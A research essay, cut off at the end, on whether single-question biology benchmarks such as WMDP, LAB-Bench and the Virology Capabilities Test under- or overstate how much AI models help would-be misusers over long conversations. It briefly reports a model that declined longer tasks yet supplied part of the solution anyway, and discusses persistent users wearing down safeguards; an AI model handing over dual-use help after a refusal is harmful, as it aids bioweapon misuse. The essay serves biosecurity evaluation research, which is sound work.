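# Why single-turn biology benchmarks may underestimate the risk of AI help over extended interactions

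## How biology benchmarks test a model

A biology benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Researchers use it to measure how much a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, knows about the life sciences. Some benchmarks focus on dual-use knowledge, which helps vaccine researchers but could also help someone trying to make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model and publish many of the scores. Outsiders treat the scores as one sign of how much the model could help someone with bad intentions.

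Most biology benchmarks are single-turn evaluations, in which the model answers one question and a grader marks the answer. People with a hard problem usually ask, try something, come back with what went wrong and ask again, perhaps for weeks and perhaps with several models at once. Researchers disagree about whether this difference makes the benchmarks understate the danger.

### Questions, keys and baselines

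This invented item, which is much easier than any real one, shows the main formats. A pupil sows beans in two trays, puts one on a sunny windowsill and the other in a dark cupboard, and waters both equally. Ten days later, the seedlings in the cupboard are pale yellow and taller than those on the windowsill. Which of these statements are correct?

- A. The cupboard seedlings have been living on food stored in the bean.
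- B. They are pale because they have made little chlorophyll.
- C. They are taller because they have photosynthesized more.
- D. They would probably turn green after some days on the windowsill.
- E. They are pale because the pupil gave them too much water.

The correct set is A, B and D. A single-choice version would offer four explanations of the pale color, only one of them right, and a model that guessed blindly would score 25%. The choose-all version is much harsher, because the usual rule is all or nothing. Reflection, a company whose model Beam anyone can download, writes the rule out in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set that the model selects, then over N questions

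Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where the term after the sum sign is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they don't. A model that picks A and B but misses D gets nothing, the same as a model that picks C and E. Five statements allow 32 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing is close to useless.

This rule makes scores much lower than a reader used to school exams would expect. If a model judges each of a question's seven statements correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the whole question right only 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). On the same assumptions, someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time scores about 21%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also used a more lenient measure, the number of statements one would have to add or remove to reach the correct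 set. In the bean example, that number is 1 for the model that picked A and B, and 5 for the model that picked C and E.

In a short-answer test, the model gets no options to choose from and has to write out why the seedlings are pale. A grader then checks the text against a rubric of points it must contain and errors it must avoid. The grader is often another model. Reflection, for example, had three language models vote on every answer in a 96-question short-answer test.

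In long tasks, the model works by itself on a computer with software tools, and a program or a jury of models checks the end product. In one design task, Reflection allowed 800 messages and two and a half hours per attempt. Those messages pass between the model and its tools, so even a long test can run without a person taking part. Beam passed 23 of its 28 completed attempts and solved each of the ten problems at least once in three tries. A model's apparent capability therefore depends partly on how many tries testers give it. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to show the best it can do through prompting, tools or repetition.

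A model's percentage score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison, so testers give the same questions to trained biologists to set an expert baseline. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe, the experts had not seen the question before, had 15 to 30 minutes to answer it, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The ban on colleagues matters because biologists solve many laboratory problems by asking each other. A model that scores above this baseline has outperformed specialists who worked alone for at most 30 minutes per question.

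### Three benchmarks and where models stand on them

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the safety reports of eight developers and found that the developers kept using the same three public benchmarks.

The oldest of these benchmarks is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced its 4,157 four-choice questions, which cover biology (1,273 questions), chemistry and computer security. The questions test knowledge closely related to the dangerous material but deliberately leave out the material itself. To check whether this proxy works, the researchers gave two models 122 biology questions that they had held back as too sensitive to release. Each model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, which is decent evidence that scores on the public set reflect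 knowledge of the sensitive material.

Li and colleagues also wanted a way to measure "unlearning", which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Their method lowered one model's score on the biology questions from 76% to 31%, not far above the score expected from guessing. Models that haven't undergone unlearning have scored higher, though they had little room to improve. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78% and 86% for four models with public weights. These scores show saturation, which means they are so high and close together that the test can no longer be used to tell models apart.

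LAB-Bench, also released in 2024, by the research organization FutureHouse, covers a biologist's daily work, such as finding facts in papers, reading figures, searching databases, handling DNA sequences and spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols. It has no special focus on danger. It uses multiple choice because that is easy to grade. By 2026, models scored near the maximum or above humans on several parts of it, and Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) published a harder successor, *LABBench2*, with more than 1,900 tasks. Most of these have no answer options, and the model must often find the right paper or open the right file itself. Accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower than on the old version, depending on the model and the type of task. The researchers attribute the drop to the open answers and more realistic settings.

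In this case, the more realistic test made the models look weaker, so simple tests do not always underestimate a model. But Laurent and colleagues say their new version still simplifies research, including bench work and repeated attempts over days or weeks. OpenAI had already rewritten LAB-Bench's protocol questions without answer options. Its 2026 safety report, *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, lists that open-ended version in the same table as a closed-ended knowledge test and a virology test in which the model must choose all the correct answers.

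The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the most demanding of the three and the most relevant to concerns about biological weapons. SecureBio, an organization that works on preventing pandemics, introduced it in 2025. It tests whether a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment by working out what went wrong or what to do next. Much of the knowledge this takes is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and rarely write it down. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, about two thirds of them with an image. The test excludes material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

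Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions picked to match their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to them. People still quote that figure, but it is out of date. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outscored every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outsider's summary of the company's own report. Models that anyone can download are now close behind, if they are behind at all. On the text-only questions of a July 2026 revision, the best of 13 in Reflection's comparison scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. The revised test has different questions and this part of it has no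 images, so that score can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's.

Specialists fail four in five VCT questions about their own field, partly because of the all-or-nothing scoring rule. SecureBio thinks that each answer in the key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that models are surprisingly good at matching such a consensus while individual experts are worse at it than anyone expected. SecureBio also noticed a few cases where models' answers consistently differed from the key, so the key may be wrong there and the highest achievable score may be below 100%. The VCT has not saturated in the way WMDP has. But on a sister test about human pathogens, the five best models in Reflection's comparison scored within one point of each other, and all 13 models beat the expert baseline. SecureBio now keeps a public dashboard of scores, partly to notice when a test stops being informative.

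### From a score to a risk

Suppose a model does very well on all of this. For the score to mean danger, a chain of further things has to be true:

1. The model answers correctly.
2. A user can obtain the answer.
3. The user can act on it, with real equipment and his or her own hands.
4. The user does better than the same person would have done without the model.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) moves in much the same order from quiz scores to written plans to laboratory work. The company argues that a model's usefulness should be judged against the most easily accessible alternative, which is the internet. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. Any current model can explain the pale seedlings in the bean question, but the uplift is close to zero because the first page of search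 results explains them too.

A single-turn score directly measures whether the model answers correctly. SecureBio removed searchable questions from the VCT, so VCT scores also give some indication of how the model compares with the internet, since a non-expert with a search engine would presumably fail the remaining questions. But nobody in the test uses the answers for anything. Reflection cautions that its own VCT results do not directly assess willingness to help with harm, success in a laboratory, or any gain to a user.

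Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. This is reasonable if one answer to one question draws out most of what a model can offer. If a long conversation can draw out much more, a model with a low score might still be able to help with misuse.

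A model may know an answer that its developer's safeguards keep from the user. These safeguards include trained refusals, filters that block certain topics, and checks on who holds an account. A benchmark score can therefore confuse what a model knows with what a user can get from it. When SecureBio ran its pathogen test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the model refused more than 90% of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. If refusals count as wrong answers, Opus 4 scores below 10% and appears to know little about the subject. If they are excluded, it appears to be an expert, though perhaps only because the questions it was willing to answer were easier. For the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI switched off its biology filter so that SecureBio could measure the model's knowledge with less interference from safeguards. SecureBio also found that on some longer tasks the model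 declined and then supplied part of the solution anyway.

Some tests measure only a model's willingness to answer. One from SecureBio has 398 requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Beam, which scored 52% on the text-only VCT questions, refused 65% of the requests it should refuse and answered 97% of the harmless ones. This test is also single-turn, and Reflection warns that it cannot show how well a model resists a persistent user.

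Developers increasingly report what a model can do separately from what its safeguards let users do. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, its model Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, but the company passes requests about virology and other dual-use subjects to a weaker model. Anthropic also sorts its models by two thresholds, CB-1 for those that could help make known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for those that could help make novel ones. In June 2026 it placed its model Mythos 5 in CB-1 but not CB-2, though it was less confident about ruling out CB-2 than it had been for earlier models. It added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

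Nearly all of these benchmarks leave out extended interaction, in which a person uses one or more models on the same task over hours, days or weeks. Multi-turn evaluations, which score conversations whose later messages depend on earlier answers, capture some of this, but the conversations may last only minutes. Zhang and colleagues gave people with little or no laboratory experience up to 13 hours on a task, with access to several models. They reasoned that a single-shot score could overstate or understate how much models can help people. Someone who can question several models for hours, and check one against another, might learn much more than any single answer contains. The participants did far better than people who had only the internet, but they often scored lower than the models did alone.

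## The case that single questions understate the risk

Zhang and colleagues write that testing a model with a single query "likely underestimates the risk of assistance across an extended interaction." Elsewhere in the paper they are less certain, saying that such tests could err in either direction and only that hours of conversation could help "at least in theory". They ran their trial to find out how much it actually helps.

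They support "likely" by citing two papers from 2024, both about whether safeguards hold up over several messages. Those papers are relevant to what a user can get out of a model, but they don't show that the help becomes more accurate or more useful as a conversation goes on. That question would matter even for a model with no safeguards. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, concludes that evaluation should move beyond single questions to interactive tasks. That could raise or lower the estimate of risk, depending on what interaction adds, and it could add at least six things.

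### What a conversation could add

Suppose the pupil with the bean trays sows again and this time nothing comes up. She asks a model why, but doesn't mention how deep she sowed the beans, how wet the soil is or how cold the windowsill gets at night, so the model lists the usual causes. Then she digs up a bean and reports in a follow-up that it is soft and smells bad. With that detail, the model can drop most of the list and give her an answer that fits her tray: the bean has rotted, probably because she watered it too much.

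Models rarely need to ask for more details to answer a benchmark question, because the expert who wrote it has usually included the relevant ones. A high score therefore shows what the model can do for someone who knows which details matter. A novice often doesn't, but in a conversation the model can ask for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large international group of experts, notes that models help novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches alone would. They can also give tailored advice in real time over video and audio. Single-turn scores may be a poor guide to which models do this well. *TurnWise* (2026), which compares models' performance in single-turn and multi-turn settings, concludes that conversational ability is a distinct skill that single-turn tests don't measure, although it studied conversation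 in general rather than biology.

A model and user can also diagnose a failure in stages over a conversation. Suppose an experiment could have failed for eight equally likely reasons. An answer that names one of them has a one-in-eight chance of being right. If the model instead suggests checks that each rule out half the remaining reasons, and the user reports the results, three rounds are enough to find the cause. The extra information comes from the user's reports, and no amount of knowledge in the model could replace it. In practice, a novice may do a check badly or misdescribe the result, which sends the conversation in the wrong direction. The VCT tests troubleshooting, but each question covers one step and provides the evidence upfront.

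Over an extended interaction, unlike in a single-turn test, a user can learn from an error message, a textbook or a dead seedling that an answer was wrong, and tell the model. This may help more than one would expect, because models are bad at spotting their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how well models correct errors in their own output with how well they correct errors that come from outside, and found an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. The models mostly had the ability to correct themselves but weren't using it, since prompting them with a word of the kind that introduces a correction reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. A user who reports that something didn't work may have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised the share of participants' responses with a major error correction by 37 percentage points, although the confidence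 interval runs from 6 to 67. They suspect that error correction explains more of the benefit than explanations or information gathering do, but only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help.

Comparing models' answers can reveal errors, because if three models give incompatible answers, at least two are wrong. This check takes little effort, but it works only when the models make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

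Taking a majority vote across models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question agreed on the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, worse than the best single model (90.5%). The difficulty was recognizing the right answer. A user who can check answers independently could beat the vote, but a novice who can't may do worse than someone who just trusts the best model. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, about half of the participants with model access expressed uncertainty when they compared answers across models. That is a sensible reaction to disagreement, but it can also lead a person to drop the right answer.

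Agreement among models can also be misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in an exploratory check on 46 difficult science questions, that models from different companies shared some of their confident errors. If every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found almost no such questions in multiple-choice tests, but did find them when models had to answer the same science questions without options. People don't usually give a chatbot a set of options, so the multiple-choice result probably overstates how well asking several models works.

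Users also learn as they go, which a benchmark misses because it starts afresh with each question. Someone whose first attempt failed can ask a better question next time. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest that people with basic university biology may gain more from models than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a novice who learns from the first week of conversation gets more out of the second. But people can also copy answers for weeks without learning much. Zhang and colleagues found that access to models made no significant difference to how often participants explained things independently.

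Some AI help does not depend on the user's skill. Chan and colleagues describe "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan, call other programs and act on the results, and argue that it can make a system more capable than the model alone. Junior researchers successfully ran gene-editing experiments with one such system. In another case, scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high correctly directed a liquid-handling robot in three laboratory validation experiments. Long tasks like Reflection's, in which a model works alone with software tools, already measure part of this effect. Tool use is therefore a good reason to run longer tests, but those tests do not necessarily need human participants.

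### A dialogue study and the objection to it

In the best-known argument of this kind, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments underestimate the risk because they assume that weapons work requires tacit knowledge and rely on benchmarks that leave out how AI can help both novices and skilled people. Brent and McKelvey point to people without formal training who carried out complex technical work, and they identify "elements of success" in such work that a model can describe in words. To show that models can do this, they held dialogues with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and report that the models gave accurate guidance through a long and dangerous task.

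In a version of the study that the policy research organization RAND published in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey call for benchmarks based on the structure of a whole task, to test whether a model can guide someone through every element needed for success. The dialogues are some evidence that even 2024 models could give accurate help across many linked questions, which a score on separate questions can't establish. But the two researchers held the conversations and judged the guidance to be accurate themselves, so the study doesn't show that a novice would have asked the same questions or noticed a wrong answer.

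That gap is the basis of the main objection to arguments of this type. Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of weapons programs, makes the objection in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, without naming Brent and McKelvey. She writes that users who don't know the field can't judge whether a model's answers are accurate. Even flawless instructions wouldn't give them laboratory skills, or the expertise to adjust a procedure to local conditions. Her example is a Soviet production site that received extensive protocols from the institute behind a weapon's design. The site still needed five years, and its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work alongside them.

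Part of this objection is stronger against written instructions than against conversation. A protocol can't adapt to a site where the water or the equipment is different, but an adviser who hears what went wrong might be able to. The Soviet site started working after such advisers arrived. But they could see the equipment and work with their hands, and Ouagrham-Gormley holds that some tacit knowledge passes only between people who work side by side, sometimes without either of them noticing. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often a beginner can notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough for a model to help. One can give that frequency a symbol and see how much depends on it.

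### A task of ten steps

Suppose a task has n steps, and a model answers the question at each step correctly with probability p. If the answer is wrong, the user notices with probability d and asks once more, and the new answer is again correct with probability p. All steps have to succeed, and each is independent of the others. A step then succeeds with probability

s = p + (1 − p)dp

and the whole task with probability sⁿ. The first term covers answers that are right immediately. The second covers answers that are wrong (1 − p), that the user catches (d), and that come out right on the second try (p).

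A user can also do damage by distrusting a right answer and replacing it with something worse. If this happens with probability w, the first term shrinks and

s = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)dp

The table gives the results for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and a task of ten steps.

| Wrong answers noticed (d) | Right answers discarded (w) | Success on one step | Success on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
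| 0 | 0 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 88% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 94% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 74% | 5% |

The same model can leave one user with a 5% chance of finishing the task and another with a 56% chance. The benchmark measures p, but these two users differ only in d and w.

The fourth row shows when interaction stops helping. Comparing the two formulas with p shows that the user improves on the model's first answers only if (1 − p)d is greater than w. At 80% accuracy, someone who catches half of the model's errors loses the whole benefit by discarding one right answer in ten. As models improve, this condition becomes harder to meet, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to discard by mistake. With a model that is right 95% of the time, even a user who catches every error does worse than the model's first answers after discarding more than 5%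 of the right ones. This may partly explain why participants with models often scored lower than the models alone in Zhang and colleagues' trial.

Whether the 80% score underestimates success on the whole task depends on how one uses it. As a direct forecast, it is too high in every row of the table. Even a user who notices every error and retries once completes all ten steps only 66% of the time. (With unlimited retries, the success rate can exceed 80%, but only if the user notices more than about 91% of errors.) Few people would use the score that way, though, and a more careful analyst would raise it to the tenth power and predict 11%. That prediction is too low if the user catches errors without discarding many right answers, and too high for the user in the last row.

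Uplift is the comparison that matters most for risk. Suppose a person with only the internet gets each step right half the time on the first try, a person with the model gets it right 80% of the time, and both notice half of their errors. On a single question, the person with the model is 1.6 times as likely to be right on the first try. On the ten-step task, the person with the model succeeds 28% of the time and the person without it 0.9%, a ratio of about 31. The single question therefore badly understates the uplift measured as a ratio, but it is about right for the difference in percentage points, which is 30 on the single question and 27 on the task.

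Small improvements near the top of the scale are also easy to underrate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the version of the model without error correction. The number of steps after which success falls to one half is then

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 80% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 3 steps without a mistake. The number of steps rises to 7 at 90% accuracy and 69 at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles it, from 34 to 69. On a benchmark close to saturation, a one-point gain looks like noise, and it may not show up if the answer key contains a few errors. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests understate continued progress on long tasks.

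### How often errors get caught

There is little direct evidence on d for people who use models in biology, but researchers have debated a similar quantity for AI agents that work alone. METR, which measures the length of the tasks agents can complete, found that success declines as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fits these results about as well as METR's own curve. This is the model above with d at zero, counted in minutes rather than steps. In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

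Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The success rate of people who did the same tasks fell more slowly as the tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6% success at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord thought the people might have been better at correcting themselves, or that the curve might mix people of different ability.

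Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord has since changed his mind about the agents, concluding in 2026 that their failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao replies that success curves can't show this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce exactly the same curve as agents that become more reliable during a task. So d can't be determined from such a curve, however good the data are.

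METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined transcripts of failed runs and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked, but still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. Software usually gives feedback within seconds, whereas a biology experiment may take days to fail and may not reveal why, so d is probably lower in biology for the same model. Chan and colleagues want future evaluations to measure recovery from failure separately from information gathering, planning, troubleshooting and physical execution.

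### Where the steps are not independent

The formula assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which is optimistic. A model that has failed a question once is more likely to fail it again, because the first failure suggests that the question is hard for it. If a retry works only 20% of the time, a user who notices 90% of errors finishes the ten-step task 17% of the time, not 56%. Noticing an error and fixing it are separate abilities, a distinction that *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) credits to earlier work on how models correct themselves. A second model may be no better at fixing the error if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

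A model's own mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came in one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in the main experiment fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. When the researchers put more wrong totals into the conversation history, accuracy on later turns dropped further. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not. Removing the earlier history also helped the models that had the problem. The leading models now reason at length, so the effect is a weaker objection than it was in 2025 to the claim that single questions understate the risk.

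But reasoning doesn't make p constant. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao compared accuracy on the same opening steps when those steps were the whole task and when the task was twice as long. Accuracy was lower in the longer task every time. The largest part of the effect seems to come from the longer lists the models had to work through in the prompt. A score from short questions may therefore be too high for the same question in the middle of a long job, and multiplying such scores would then overstate success.

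Variation between tasks, by contrast, raises the completion rate above what the average score predicts. Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions correctly in half of all tasks and 65% in the other half. Its average is still 80%, but it completes the easier tasks 60% of the time and the harder ones about 1% of the time, or 31% overall. Multiplying the average score across the questions in a task gives only 11%. The user catches no errors in this example, yet the completion rate is slightly higher than the 28% for a user who catches half of them. So if people finish long tasks more often than the model's benchmark score predicts, a researcher can't conclude that the conversation helped, because the model may just have been very good at some of the tasks.

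Multiplying probabilities can also understate success when a stage can be completed in more than one way but the estimate counts only one route. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, and add that the product is exact only if each probability assumes that all the earlier stages succeeded. If two independent routes each work 60% of the time, the stage succeeds 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). That figure assumes that the person tries the second route whenever the first fails, but a beginner who doesn't notice the failure has no reason to.

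## The case that benchmark scores overstate what users gain

Beginners who don't notice failures are also central to the opposite argument, that benchmark scores make models look more useful to novices than they are. The expert who writes a benchmark question supplies the relevant details, uses the right technical terms and asks something that has an answer. A novice has to do all of this without knowing the field. The pupil with the rotten beans might ask whether her seed packet was too old, and a model could answer that perfectly without bringing her any closer to the cause.

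When the model gives the right answer, the novice still has to recognize it, often among wrong suggestions, and decide to follow it. If people often fail to get the right answer from the model, or fail to recognize and follow it, uplift can be close to zero however high the model scores.

### Medical advice for the public

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a preregistered randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups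 could talk to a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as much as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. If about a third of the assisted answers included a relevant condition, the control group's rate was about 47%. Judging by the models' scores alone, access to a model should have raised that rate by nearly 50 percentage points, but it lowered it by more than 10. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not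 significantly different from the control group.

A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so in about a quarter of cases the user never got an answer that the model could have given. In an even larger share, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

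In the ten-step calculation above, discarding one right answer in ten was enough to cancel the benefit of catching half the errors. When the model offered these participants a right answer, they left it out about half the time. The comparison is rough, since they had to choose among several suggestions instead of accepting or rejecting a single one.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the transcripts. In 16, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. Several users mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.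 Untrained people can catch some errors, though. Some steered the conversation away from a model's mistake, and one seems to have held back a detail on purpose to test the model's suggestions with it later.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where people scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a model playing the patient, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on a scenario didn't predict how real people would do on it. Adding turns may therefore not fix single-turn benchmarks, because a multi-turn evaluation with a simulated user can also overstate what people gain.

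Someone who thinks benchmarks understate the risk can reply that the trial is old, since it ran from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues also call their result a lower bound on performance. But they are unsure whether better models will help real users or just widen the gap between the knowledge models contain and what users get from it. A model that prompts users for missing details, as a doctor does, should reduce the loss from incomplete descriptions. It's less clear that it would help people recognize the right suggestion.

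Another reply is that the participants had no training and little reason to persist. They received £2.25 for working through invented cases, whereas someone with their own project has weeks to learn how to use a model. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how users change as they gain experience. They add that a null result sometimes means a tool delivers its help badly, not that the help is useless. But while some users learn with experience when to trust a tool, others get worse because they come to trust it too much. Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a model did only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

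Medicine is also an imperfect analogy for dangerous biology. The trial's scenarios covered common conditions, and the control group could consult a public website that explains them to lay people. The internet is presumably much less useful for specialized laboratory work, which leaves a model more room to help. Participants also made one decision and never found out whether it was wrong, while someone running an experiment eventually sees that it has failed. On the other hand, a beginner in a laboratory may not know how to describe what is in the dish, while anyone can describe a headache. The difference in how useful the internet is seems the most important, because the trial's negative result depends on the control group having done fairly well.

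### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Even a user who eventually tells the model everything may get worse help than one who says it all at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting tasks from single-turn benchmarks into pieces. One arithmetic problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for a snowball fight. The number he makes an hour, the number he wants and the rate of melting follow in separate messages. A model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

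The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on 600 tasks, which included programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. Models that averaged 90% when they got the whole task at once averaged 65% when it came in pieces across several messages. Across all six kinds of task, models lost an average of 39% relative to their own scores on the full version. Rewording the tasks explains little of the loss, because models that got all the pieces as a list in a single message kept 95.1% of their original performance.

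Laban and colleagues trace the loss to several behaviors. The models tried to answer before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their earlier wrong answers even after the user supplied the missing facts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long replies that introduced more assumptions. Reasoning models did no better than the others, partly because their replies were even longer.

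Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran every task ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. The score at the 90th percentile, which they call aptitude, fell by only 16% when the task came in pieces, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. This matters a lot for misuse, because a persistent user can start again and would lose little if they can tell a good run from a bad one, while a novice who can't gets something closer to the average. Repeating all the details at the end of the conversation also helped. It raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, though the model had scored 93.0% with the whole task in one message.

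Newer models still do worse when a task comes in pieces, but estimates of how much worse vary widely. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward, the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a much larger drop for GPT-5.2, from above 90% to 48.5%, on four of the six kinds of task. When Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran all six, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Models score low on the two kinds that Liu and colleagues left out even when the whole task comes in one message, so their scores have less room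 to fall.

Scores also drop on tests built on other material. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, reports that GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups. Follow-up questions may be harder, however. GPT-5's lower score was still slightly above the 58.2 that GPT-4o got on opening questions, so progress between models can make up for the drop within a conversation. On *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of requests that require software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6% by the second follow-up, though the way the test grades follow-ups may account for some of the drop.

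Researchers disagree about whether models will keep doing worse when a task arrives in pieces. Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between user and model, because the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption. When they had a second model rewrite the conversation as one clear request, scores rose by 20 to 24 points. They argue that larger models and better training alone can't close the gap, because a vague user leaves out information that no model can recover. But in *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to handle such tasks, and these reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. This suggests that developers can fix much of the loss with better training.

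In the version published in 2026, Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of natural dialogue. They think the losses in real conversations are probably larger, because their simulated users never misunderstood a term or gave up, and because a model got credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation. But the design leaves out the main reason to expect a conversation to help. Both versions of a task contain the same information, so the test compares a user who gives it all at once with one who gives it gradually. Someone whose lab experiment has just failed has learned something that nobody could have put in the first message.

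### The first biology trials

Two controlled studies published in early 2024 also tested directly whether long use of a model helps people plan a biological attack. Concern had grown after a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots gave non-scientists dual-use information, but that exercise had no control group.

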